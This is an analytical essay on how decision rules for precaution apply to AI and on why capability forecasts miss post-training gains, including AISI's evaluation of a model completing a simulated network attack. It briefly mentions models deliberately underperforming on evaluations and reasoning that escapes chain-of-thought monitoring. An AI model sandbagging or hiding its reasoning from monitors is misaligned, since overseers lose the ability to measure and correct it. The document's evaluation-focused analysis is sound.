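Option value works within ordinary probability. A more radical approach starts from the observation that many people dislike unknown odds as such. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. If one ball is drawn for a prize, most people would rather bet on red than on black, but most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No set of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first implies that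 black is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely. In both cases people prefer the bet with known odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned it into a decision rule. A person who can't settle on one probability keeps a whole set of them, C, and values each option a by its lowest expected utility across the set:

V(a) = min over p in C of E_p[u(a)]

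Suppose the company can say only that the same model, with its benefit of 15 and possible harm of 100, has between a 5% and a 20% chance of causing that harm. The expected value of releasing it is 10 if the chance is 5% and −5 if it is 20%. Under the rule, the lowest value decides, so the company should not release the model. If better forecasting narrows the range to between 8% and 12%, the lowest value becomes 3 and the company may go ahead. The company's best guess could be 10% in both cases, so unpredictability changes the decision on its own, as the strong version of the argument for precaution requires.

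However, someone has to choose the range, and the answer can depend entirely on that choice. The same caution also applies to holding back. If holding back would let a less careful rival take the lead, and the chance that the rival causes the same harm is between zero and 10%, then holding back has a value of −10 under the rule, and release is the better choice. This example puts numbers on Sunstein's objection that there are risks on every side. A government that is ambiguity-averse about new models but not about the effects of its own restrictions is applying the rule to only one of the two options.

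Decision theorists also object that the rule can make people abandon their own plans. Suppose a person has chosen "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", and someone will then tell her whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win and she doesn't care which she holds. If it isn't, she is left with a bet on black and would rather have one on red. She can work out beforehand that neither answer would make her glad of her choice and that one would make her want to change it. A regulator that used the rule to plan its response to future test results could be in the same position.

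The 2023 article *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* argues that risk avoidance is a better basis for precaution than ambiguity aversion. Risk avoidance means giving extra weight to worse outcomes even when the odds are known. For instance, someone might treat every one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe as if it were two in a thousand. That person would be more careful than expected value requires, but equally careful about a well-measured chance and a guess of the same size. If the article is right, there can be a good case for precaution that gives no special weight to unpredictability.

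### Choosing by the worst case

Maximin ignores probabilities and compares only the worst outcomes, which can lead to absurd choices. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first option, even if it is 99% certain that the choice is between 7 and 15.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limited the rule in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), drawing on John Rawls. Maximin is reasonable, in his view, when four conditions hold:

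- Nobody can know the likelihoods of the outcomes, or any knowledge of them is extremely insecure.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Buying insurance is his everyday example. People give up a modest sum that they won't greatly miss to avoid a ruinous loss.

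AI fits some of these conditions better than others. Likelihoods are unknown for an ability that nobody has thought to test, but not for scores on familiar tests. The hardest condition to meet is that people care only slightly about the gains, because they would care a lot about a drug that saves 10,000 lives a year. The encyclopedia attributes to Aldred the reply that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. Many people would accept this for human extinction, but few would for a wave of cybercrime.

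The guaranteed minimum also has to be acceptable. If a pause could end with a rival causing the same catastrophe, both options have the same worst case and maximin doesn't favour either. To use the rule at all, a government must know the possible outcomes and be able to rank them, and a government with no idea what a model might do seems unable to do this. A supporter of maximin can answer that people can name the outcome without foreseeing the capability, since many different abilities could lead to mass death. But the supporter then has to show that some route to that outcome is realistic, and pointing out that capabilities are unpredictable doesn't show this.

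Tokson recommends maximin for AI, but he also argues that forecasters can estimate the probability of extinction step by step. If they can, Gardiner's condition for using maximin, that the likelihoods are unknown, is not met. Tokson also accepts that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers judge that the benefits of AI innovation probably outweigh its harms. That concession is sensible, but it amounts to weighing outcomes by their likelihood, which maximin forbids.

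Bognar, another critic whom the encyclopedia discusses, considers Gardiner's principle redundant. When nobody knows the odds, he would treat all outcomes as equally likely and maximise expected utility. Anyone would reject an option with even odds of a small gain and a disaster, which is also what maximin recommends. The usual reply is that assigning equal odds assumes knowledge that nobody has. The odds also depend on how one lists the outcomes. "Catastrophe" has a probability of one half if the only alternative is "no catastrophe", but one third if "no catastrophe" is split into "prosperity" and "stagnation". Still, Bognar shows that defending a cautious policy rarely requires maximin.

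A more awkward problem with Gardiner's principle is that finding out the danger is substantial can relax the restriction. While the chance of harm is unknown, a company that follows the principle may have to hold its model back. If research then establishes that the chance is 10%, the principle no longer applies, and the model in the earlier example is worth releasing under expected value.

Maximin is also not the only rule that works without probabilities. The encyclopedia describes a case from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which a lake seems to be dying and a chemical might save it, but with some harm to animals that drink the water. Maximin implies leaving the lake alone, because the worst result of treatment is a dead lake and harm to the animals as well. The minimax regret rule, which minimises the largest shortfall from what one could have achieved, implies treating it. Hansson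 prefers maximin, while the economists Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits. Both rules are arguably precautionary, yet they lead to opposite actions. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues, in reply to Gardiner, that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than his single principle does.

### Very large harms with small probabilities

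Ignorance can also matter a great deal within standard expected utility theory. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that people who are unsure about the structure of a system should assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes, which gives the distribution "fat tails". New data don't remove the effect, because observations of extremes are always scarce.

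Suppose the forecast on the capability scale is again 100. If the developer knows that the standard deviation is 5, the chance of a score above 120 is about one in 32,000. If it has to estimate the standard deviation from only four past forecast errors, and the estimate is also 5, a standard Bayesian calculation replaces the normal distribution with Student's t. The chance of exceeding 120 is then about one in 124, roughly 250 times as high. The chance of exceeding 110 becomes only about 2.5 times as high, rising from 2.3% to 5.8%, so a short forecasting record proportionally increases the chance of the largest surprises most.

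How much this adds to expected harm depends on how fast damages rise compared with how fast probabilities fall in the tail, which Weitzman (2011) described as a race. Far out in this t distribution, doubling the distance from the forecast divides the probability by about 16. If the harm grows less than sixteenfold over the same distance, extreme cases add less and less to the total, which stays finite. But if the harm doubles every five points without limit, the expected harm is infinite, although it would be finite with a normal distribution. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" is a general result of this kind. As Nordhaus (2010) summarises it, the expected loss from low-probability, high-consequence events is indefinitely large under limited conditions about the uncertainty and people's aversion to risk.

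Those conditions are the main point of dispute. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of distributions, but concluded that the theorem doesn't apply to a wide range of uncertain situations. According to Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe*, Nordhaus calculated that the theorem implies the world should pay $10 trillion to remove a one-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid strike. The world spent perhaps $4 million a year on finding and tracking dangerous asteroids. Governments may be neglecting asteroids, so low spending doesn't prove the theorem wrong, but few people would defend spending $10 trillion. Weitzman wrote in 2011 that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technical details.

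For AI, the simple ideas hold up better than the theorem. Harm to people now alive has an upper limit, so its expected value is finite. But that limit is very high, and nobody has enough data to say how quickly the probability falls as harm approaches it. An infinite expected harm wouldn't help policymakers anyway. If a pause also leaves some chance of unlimited harm, both pausing and continuing have infinite expected harm, and the calculation can't rank them.

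The philosopher Corey Dethier thinks Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree less about evidence or theory than about which possibilities should count in political decisions. Gardiner has to make the same judgement when he limits maximin to realistic outcomes. A government using either approach still has to decide which catastrophes to take seriously.

### Two companies with the same estimate

We can now compare the rules using the earlier case of two companies, one with a long forecasting record and one that is guessing, which both put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand. Suppose that training has a benefit of 1, the catastrophe has a harm of 500, and the first company's figure is exact. The guessing company thinks the true chance is either one in 10,000 or one in 100, and considers the lower figure ten times as likely, which averages one in a thousand.

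| Rule | Company with a record | Company that is guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of training now | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected value if free research first reveals the true chance | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| Lowest expected value across the plausible chances | 0.5 | −4 |
| Maximin under Gardiner's conditions | Does not apply | Do not train |

In an expected-value calculation, unpredictability only scales the possible harm, and sometimes it scales it down. The fat-tail argument also fits within this calculation. It may show that the guessing company should have reported a higher chance of catastrophe or allowed for a worse one, but once the company has corrected its estimate, the argument adds nothing more to the expected harm.

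Ambiguity aversion and maximin do make unpredictability an independent reason for precaution. Under either rule, the company that is guessing would have to stop and the other would not, even though the expected harm is the same. But unpredictability is never a sufficient reason by itself, because neither rule requires precaution unless severe harm is possible.

Option value falls between these positions. The research is worth 0.36 to the guessing company, because the company would cancel the training run if it learned that the chance was one in 100. The other company would learn nothing from the research. The guessing company therefore has more reason to wait, even if it has no special dislike of unknown odds, so the strong version of the argument is partly right. But this reason applies only if research during the delay could reduce the company's ignorance and would cost less than 0.36.

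Some moral arguments for precaution don't depend on any of these rules. The encyclopedia cites Caney's argument about climate change that if serious human rights violations are plausible, and others can avoid them without giving up their own rights, they must do so, however unlikely the violations are. On that view, both companies should probably stop, regardless of how good their forecasts are. The objection to imposing risks on people who never agreed to them also applies regardless of how well the risks are measured.

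Option value is the easiest to defend in public of the rules that treat the two companies differently, because people need to accept only that better information leads to better choices. Ambiguity aversion is reasonable for people who bear a risk whose probability others have guessed, but a government that adopts it has to justify its range of probabilities and apply the same caution to its own restrictions. Maximin suits fewer cases, those in which the catastrophe is credible, the odds are truly unknown and people can do without what they give up. The six-month pause on every model above GPT-4 demanded in the 2023 letter would rarely meet that last condition. Its supporters would do better to say what companies and governments would learn in six months that could change their decisions, or how they would use the time to make harm less likely.

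## How much training and use after pretraining add to a forecast

A company's long record of accurate forecasts may apply only to base models, and a forecast that is right about a base model can still miss much of what the released model can do. Developers forecast loss more accurately than anything else, and loss describes a model at the end of pretraining. Most users never use that version. Before release, the developer trains it further with reinforcement learning, connects it to tools and lets it work for minutes or hours on one answer. After release, other people may train it further.

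In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues made an early estimate of how much techniques applied after pretraining improve a model. To compare techniques as different as a better prompt and a web browser, they asked how much extra training computation would have raised the score by the same amount. If a model scores 40% alone and 55% with a calculator, and would need five times the training computation to reach 55% without one, the calculator has a compute-equivalent gain of five. Most of the techniques they reviewed improved scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A forecaster could allow for such techniques by treating the model as if it had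 been trained with five or twenty times as much computation.

Those figures are out of date, mainly because reinforcement learning has become a large stage of training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, note that DeepSeek spent 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one training chip) on reinforcement learning for its R1-Zero model, or 3.75% of the computation for pretraining. OpenAI's reinforcement learning grew more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. The old unit has also become hard to calculate, because it needs a curve showing how much pretraining alone would reach the same score, and few recent leading models were trained without reinforcement learning. A more direct approach is to compare models that have nearly the same loss.

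### Equal loss, unequal ability

In December 2026, Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining losses and presented both companies' losses alongside scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. The figures below appear in a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), and most also appear in Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
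|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart on the index, but their losses differ by only 0.002. Even that difference may be noise, since Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits it measured loss on a small amount of text. On the public version of the index, five points once corresponded to about a doubling of the time horizon, so a 22-point gap matters a good deal even if the two scales differ somewhat.

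GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher, which gives a rough idea of what better pretraining achieved on its own. At that rate, OpenAI would have had to cut the loss to about 0.84 to match o3 without o3's reinforcement learning. This estimate expresses the compute-equivalent gain in units of loss. It is crude because it extrapolates in a straight line from two models whose post-training may also have differed.

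Each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so the table doesn't show that Claude was better pretrained than GPT-4o. The AECI scores are easier to compare, but Anthropic tested Claude at its best internal settings and OpenAI's models at their public ones, which probably understates OpenAI's models relative to Claude. This difference in settings doesn't affect the comparison among GPT-4o, o1 and o3.

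The relationship between loss and score is unsteady even within one company, as Anthropic's 2026 models show. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points, while from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, loss fell by three times as much and the score rose by only 2 points. An unreleased model from August had nearly the same loss as Fable 5.2 (0.238 against 0.237) but scored 3.6 points lower, at 175.8. Loss is still informative, since Anthropic's unreleased November model has both the lowest loss, 0.225, and the highest score, 186.3.

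Kaplan concludes, in a passage Faisal quotes, that a model's loss usually sets a lower bound on what it can do, but no upper bound. A developer with a low-loss base model can count on at least the ability that ordinary post-training brings out. Heavier reinforcement learning may make the model much more capable without changing that loss figure. Even the lower bound assumes competent post-training. The August model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored slightly below it.

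This result is a problem for anyone using loss to decide how careful to be. A lower bound is useful to an investor, because it gives some assurance that the product will be good enough to sell, but a safety planner needs an upper bound to know that the model will stay below some dangerous level.

The timing of these gains was also hard to predict from loss. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on the public capability index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning, according to Epoch AI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that ran from 2024 into 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) points out that the acceleration at first came from OpenAI alone. Anthropic's rate of progress doubled only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that this was the same speed-up from reinforcement learning a year later, though many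 people credit coding agents. If nostalgebraist is right, a forecaster with perfect knowledge of both companies' losses would still have needed to know when each would learn to do reinforcement learning well.

### Forecasting the gains from reinforcement learning

None of this would matter much if the gains from reinforcement learning were themselves predictable. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a law like the ones for pretraining, and fitted this curve:

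R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of test problems the model solves, R₀ is its starting value, and C is the amount of computing power used for reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling R approaches, C_mid is the amount of computing power at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

A model with 8 billion parameters trained on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 closely predicted its later scores. A larger model also followed its forecast up to nearly three times the computing power used for fitting.

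Predicting the effect of doubling the computing power is a much easier test than the thousandfold extrapolations that forecasters have managed for pretraining. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and makes half its gain by 10,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 1. It scores 53% at 50,000 hours and 56% at 100,000, so a guess that the score would not change would be wrong by three points. Khatri and colleagues also fitted most of their curves only after about 1,500 GPU-hours, because the early scores were too erratic. Their method therefore forecasts the rest of a run already under way.

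The ceiling depends on choices that look minor. In one comparison, running one final calculation at higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%. Some methods that did better at first had lower ceilings, so a forecaster has to know the training recipe. Planners most need a law that relates the ceiling to the model's size and the computing power spent on pretraining it, which Khatri and colleagues left for future work.

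Their test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested forecasts on other kinds of task as well. They trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models for 200 steps, once on mathematics and once on mathematics with some programming, fitted curves to the results, and then continued training to step 350. The forecasts stayed accurate for mathematics and for the average of all tests, but were much less reliable for programming and planning.

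They compared two formulas, one with a ceiling and one that rises without limit with the logarithm of computing power. Both fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the formula without a ceiling, while the other model levelled off. At step 200, nobody could have told from the fit which run was about to slow down, and a planner would need to know that to set an upper bound.

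The side effects were hard to predict too. The same mathematics training changed the scores of Qwen and Google's Gemma in opposite directions on many unrelated tests. A company that trains a model in mathematics may therefore also make it better or worse at tasks the company wasn't testing.

### Whether the base model already had the ability

Another approach is to look for the eventual abilities in the base model before reinforcement learning begins. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes as prominent the view that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. The main evidence is that the trained model solves more problems when both models get a few attempts at each, but the base model often catches up when both get hundreds.

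For example, suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each in 10% of attempts. Training raises the first to 90% and lowers the second to zero, because it favours a strategy that suits only the first. The average score on a single attempt rises from 10% to 45%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the base model solves both almost every time, while the trained model solves only one.

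Cheng and colleagues saw this pattern most often, especially in mathematics, but also found exceptions. On a task called BoxNet, the Qwen base model succeeded on 3.8% of single attempts and solved 34% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. After training on mathematics, the figures were 9.9% and 51%, so the trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed on all 1,024 attempts. Across six benchmarks, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to show that the strategies were new, since a strategy the base model uses once in 50 attempts has a 72% chance of not appearing in 16.

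*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) explains that researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning can create knowledge that the base model lacks. The dispute matters less for forecasting than it seems to, because testers can miss abilities that the base model already has. If an ability appears once in ten thousand attempts, a tester who makes a thousand attempts will probably not see it, and will be as surprised by it later as if it were new.

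The forecast improves when the base model succeeds often enough to measure. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that base models which solved more problems over repeated attempts generally did better after reinforcement learning, and suggests using this as a check that takes little compute before that training begins. Developers often fine-tune a base model on worked examples before reinforcement learning, and a single score taken at that stage can mislead. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found cases in which repeating the same examples raised this score but left the model less room to improve, so the final model was sometimes worse. In one set of Qwen3 models, the scores before and after reinforcement learning appeared to be unrelated.

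*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) examined problems that two small base models rarely solved (at most 25 of 256 attempts). Separate reinforcement-learning runs tended to improve the same problems, so the gains were far from random. But versions of the model that had already been through such training predicted the gains better than any signal available before it. This favours a trial run of reinforcement learning on each new base model before the full run. It also means that the most informative forecast arrives after pretraining, too late for a decision about whether to pretrain the model at all.

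Forecasters can account for a change in model size more easily than a change in training recipe. The hinted forecasts of van Adrichem and colleagues worked on post-trained models because they compared members of families, such as Qwen3.5, that differ only in size. A forecaster can expect similar success when a company applies last year's post-training to a bigger model. The jump from GPT-4o to o1 was a change of recipe at the same loss, and forecasters could not have predicted it from smaller models in the GPT-4o series.

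### Tools and scaffolding

A language model on its own can only produce text. A scaffold is a program that turns that text into actions, for instance by running the code the model writes, returning the result and prompting the model for the next step. Some abilities hardly exist without a scaffold. A model that makes mistakes multiplying long numbers will get nearly all the products right if it can write and run a line of code, though its pretraining loss is the same in both cases.

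Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) made two forecasts of how well future agents would repair software, solve hacking challenges and carry out machine-learning research. One assumed that developers would put little work into prompts, tools and scaffolds, and the other assumed a lot. Publishing both is more honest than publishing only one, because it separates uncertainty about the model from uncertainty about what people will build around it. The higher forecast still relies on the scaffolds available at the time, so agents with a new kind of scaffold could exceed it without any change in the underlying model.

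### More computing time per answer

Models can also use more computing power on each answer, by reasoning for longer or by trying several approaches. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes models that stop improving at the largest amount they used per task in training from models that keep improving past it. If training never allowed more than an hour per task, the first kind gains nothing from a second hour, while the second kind may do things in a hundred hours that nobody saw it do in training. Tillman thinks improvement past the training limit is fairly recent and expects it to strengthen as companies get better at managing long tasks and at having many copies of a model work together.

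This is a particular problem for dangerous-capability evaluations, because testers and attackers divide their money differently. A tester with $5,000 and 500 tasks can spend $10 on each, while an attacker with the same budget and one target can spend all $5,000 on it. If the model keeps improving with more spending over that 500-fold range, the tester's result is weak evidence of what the attacker could do.

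Differences in how well models use extra tokens may also explain why OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in early 2026 without a matching change in the ECI or METR's own capability index. In a note published on 5 December 2026, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that a benchmark score depends on both the strength of the base model and how effectively the model uses extra tokens (summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Models can write as much as they need in the tests behind both indexes, so both factors affect the scores.

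Suppose an index rises by 14 points every year. In the first year, 12 points come from better use of output and 2 from a better base model. In the second year, the split is 4 and 10. Someone watching the index would correctly see steady progress and someone watching the loss would correctly see a sudden acceleration, but neither could have predicted the other's chart.

The METR researchers present this as a possible explanation, in a type of note that gets less review than METR's reports. One test is to look at tasks on which models must answer without writing out any reasoning, since those depend much more on the base model. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that models with lower loss do better on such tasks. That fits the METR explanation, though it doesn't show that the second factor accounts for the whole gap.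 It also means that loss may forecast how much a model can do without written reasoning better than it forecasts general ability. That property is dangerous because it makes a model harder to monitor by reading its reasoning.

### Fine-tuning by other people

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, the forecast has to cover what other people will do with them. Davidson and colleagues reported that fine-tuning costs little, so many people can afford to do it. Some of the gains may not need training. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* cites work in which researchers matched or beat reinforcement learning just by sampling from a base model in a way that favoured its more likely answers.

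Zhang and colleagues compared base models with thousands of post-trained ones. Base models scored close to the best post-trained models on tests that depend mainly on knowledge, such as MMLU-Pro, but far below them on difficult mathematics and on following instructions. With near-best post-training, a model pretrained with 10^24 operations could be expected to score about 54% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark and 83% on a test of following instructions. A base model's own score is a poor guide to these figures, because base models with more pretraining computation sometimes scored lower than those with less, while the best post-trained scores rose much more consistently.

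If dangerous abilities divide in the same way, a test of the base model would be more informative about what the model knows about virology than about whether it can carry out a long cyberattack. Nobody has shown that these abilities do divide this way, and most real misuse would need both knowledge and reasoning.

Post-training methods also keep improving after a model's parameters are published. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of post-training could raise the attainable scores without more pretraining, and that their method would show this only once newer models began to exceed the old line. The steep rise they measured in mathematics came partly from such a change and partly from newer base models. A developer can reduce the uncertainty by fine-tuning its own model for the dangerous task before publishing it, which shows what current methods can achieve. But the developer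 cannot test methods that appear after publication, when it is too late to withdraw the parameters.

### When a test understates a finished model

The same mechanisms affect evaluations of a model after training. Under-elicitation is the gap between a model's test score and the score it would get with better elicitation. An evaluator sees only the lower score, but the comparisons above give an idea of how large the gap can be.

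| What changed | Lower result | Higher result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts at BoxNet, from 1 to 1,024 (Qwen base model) | 3.8% | 34.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics, with one attempt at BoxNet (same model) | 3.8% | 9.9% |
| Numerical precision of one calculation during reinforcement learning (estimated ceiling) | 52% | 61% |
| Post-training at nearly the same loss (GPT-4o and o3, AECI) | 127 | 149 |

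The first row describes one unchanged model. An evaluator who allowed a single attempt would report that it almost always fails, but an attacker who could recognise a correct answer and keep trying would solve a third of the problems. The other rows involve further training, so they show how far a model's current performance can be from what it could achieve with more training. That gap matters when attackers can train the model themselves. The third row is the most troubling for evaluators who fine-tune a model to bring out its abilities, because a flaw in their software could lower the score by nine points and the lower score would look like a limit of the model.

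These gaps were measured on reasoning puzzles, mathematics and general benchmarks. An evaluator can't use them to correct the results of a test of biological or cyber capabilities, because the size of the gap varies so much with the task and with what the evaluator has already tried. Outside evaluators are likely to face larger gaps than the developer, since they often have less time and cannot fine-tune the model or switch off its refusals.

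An evaluator can still learn from how the score changes with effort. If it rises from 10% to 20% to 30% as the number of attempts doubles and doubles again, the test has not reached the model's limit, and the evaluator should say so when reporting the 30%. If several different methods all level off at 30%, that is better evidence of a limit, though the model could also be deliberately underperforming or need a tool nobody has built yet.

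A forecast based on the base model can also overestimate the released model, because later training can weaken some abilities. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found that fine-tuning on worked examples lowered scores on six general benchmarks by an average of 4 to 8 points. A company worried about revenue should care about such losses as much as about gains. The losses are less reassuring for safety, because the base model had the missing ability, and someone who obtains its parameters may be able to restore that ability through training.

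## How large the surprises have been and how much warning came first

Forecasts of AI capabilities can be too high or too low, so the case for precaution depends partly on how accurate they have been. A surprise supports that case most strongly when the model is much more capable than expected, its new abilities could do serious harm, and people had little time to prepare. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is the most serious recent example.

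### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at breaking into computer systems, and Anthropic withheld it from general release. The company said it had not explicitly trained the model for these abilities. They may still have been predictable, because a model that gets better at writing and debugging code will probably also get better at finding the mistakes that attackers exploit.

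On Anthropic's capability index, the AECI, a straight line through the scores of the company's leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, rose by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, scored only about 1.0 point above the line, within the margin of error. Extending the line to April 2026 would have predicted Opus 4.7's score well and Mythos Preview's poorly.

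The line was based on only eight models, so any estimate of a change in pace depends heavily on where one places the break. Anthropic calculated that if the break came at Opus 4.5, growth had nearly doubled, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it came one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth had more than quadrupled, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year.

METR's measurements could not resolve this. In May, METR's regularly updated list, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gave an early version of the model a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval includes METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, so the result is compatible with anything from no improvement to a more than fourfold one. METR also warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

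*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives better evidence about the danger. AISI has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. In one group of tests, a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level versions before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours.

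The average number of steps completed rose from 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model, to 22 for Mythos Preview. The improvement looks more sudden if one counts only complete attacks, because every earlier model had failed to finish one. Ten attempts is also a small sample. If the two models had been equally likely to finish, Mythos Preview would still have had all three successes about one time in ten.

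AISI's earlier results gave partial warning. Two years before, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks, and they had improved rapidly since. In early 2026, someone who followed those results could have predicted that a model would soon complete the simulated attack, but not which model or in which month.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access to the network. The simulated networks had no defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. The model also failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part, though, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with the equipment itself. But its performance was still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens,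 so an attacker who used more tokens might get further.

### Breaks in the trends

A lasting change of pace causes forecasters more trouble than a single model that departs from a trend without changing it, because their error grows every month. The table shows the changes of pace that Epoch AI found in its own index, the ECI, and in METR's time horizons, and the ones METR found in data from Anthropic and OpenAI.

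| Measure | When the pace changed | New pace compared with the old |
|---|---|---|
| Best ECI score | April 2024 | 1.9 times |
| METR's time horizons | October 2024 | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's AECI scores | October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | 7.1 times |

Missing a change in the rate of progress can lead to larger forecasting errors than missing a jump like Mythos Preview's. A forecaster who kept assuming the ECI's old rate of 6 points a year after reasoning models raised it to 14 would have been 8 points too low after one year and 16 after two.

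Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the acceleration was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to older results and checking how well each predicted newer ones, mainly up to six months ahead. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale) and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best predictor overall was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep getting steeper also predicted well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate.

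A fourth measure, based on a coding test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration. But the three measures that did accelerate consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best, so progress in other areas may have been steadier.

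METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the 95% confidence interval for the new pace of improvement runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times the old one. Other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Some acceleration is likely, but these figures are little help to a planner who needs to know whether progress is 10% faster or nearly three times as fast.

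The break in OpenAI's trend is much sharper. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A forecaster who extended the earlier line nine months past the break would have predicted a loss about 0.10 too high, an error larger than the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

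The break is consistent with scaling laws, because these lines track progress by date and so depend on when OpenAI decided to train a better model. OpenAI's researchers may have forecast every one of those losses accurately, in which case the break would have surprised only outsiders, who didn't know the plans.

### Rival explanations

METR thinks AI caused most of Anthropic's current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

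Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible readings, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it.

nostalgebraist has an argument for a different explanation, that Anthropic was simply late to adopt large-scale reinforcement learning. If AI assistance had added a second acceleration on top of the one in 2024, the fastest developer should now be progressing at about four times the original rate, but OpenAI and Anthropic have each sped up only once, by a factor of about two. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, when agents were much weaker, so it seems odd to need them for a similar one a year later.

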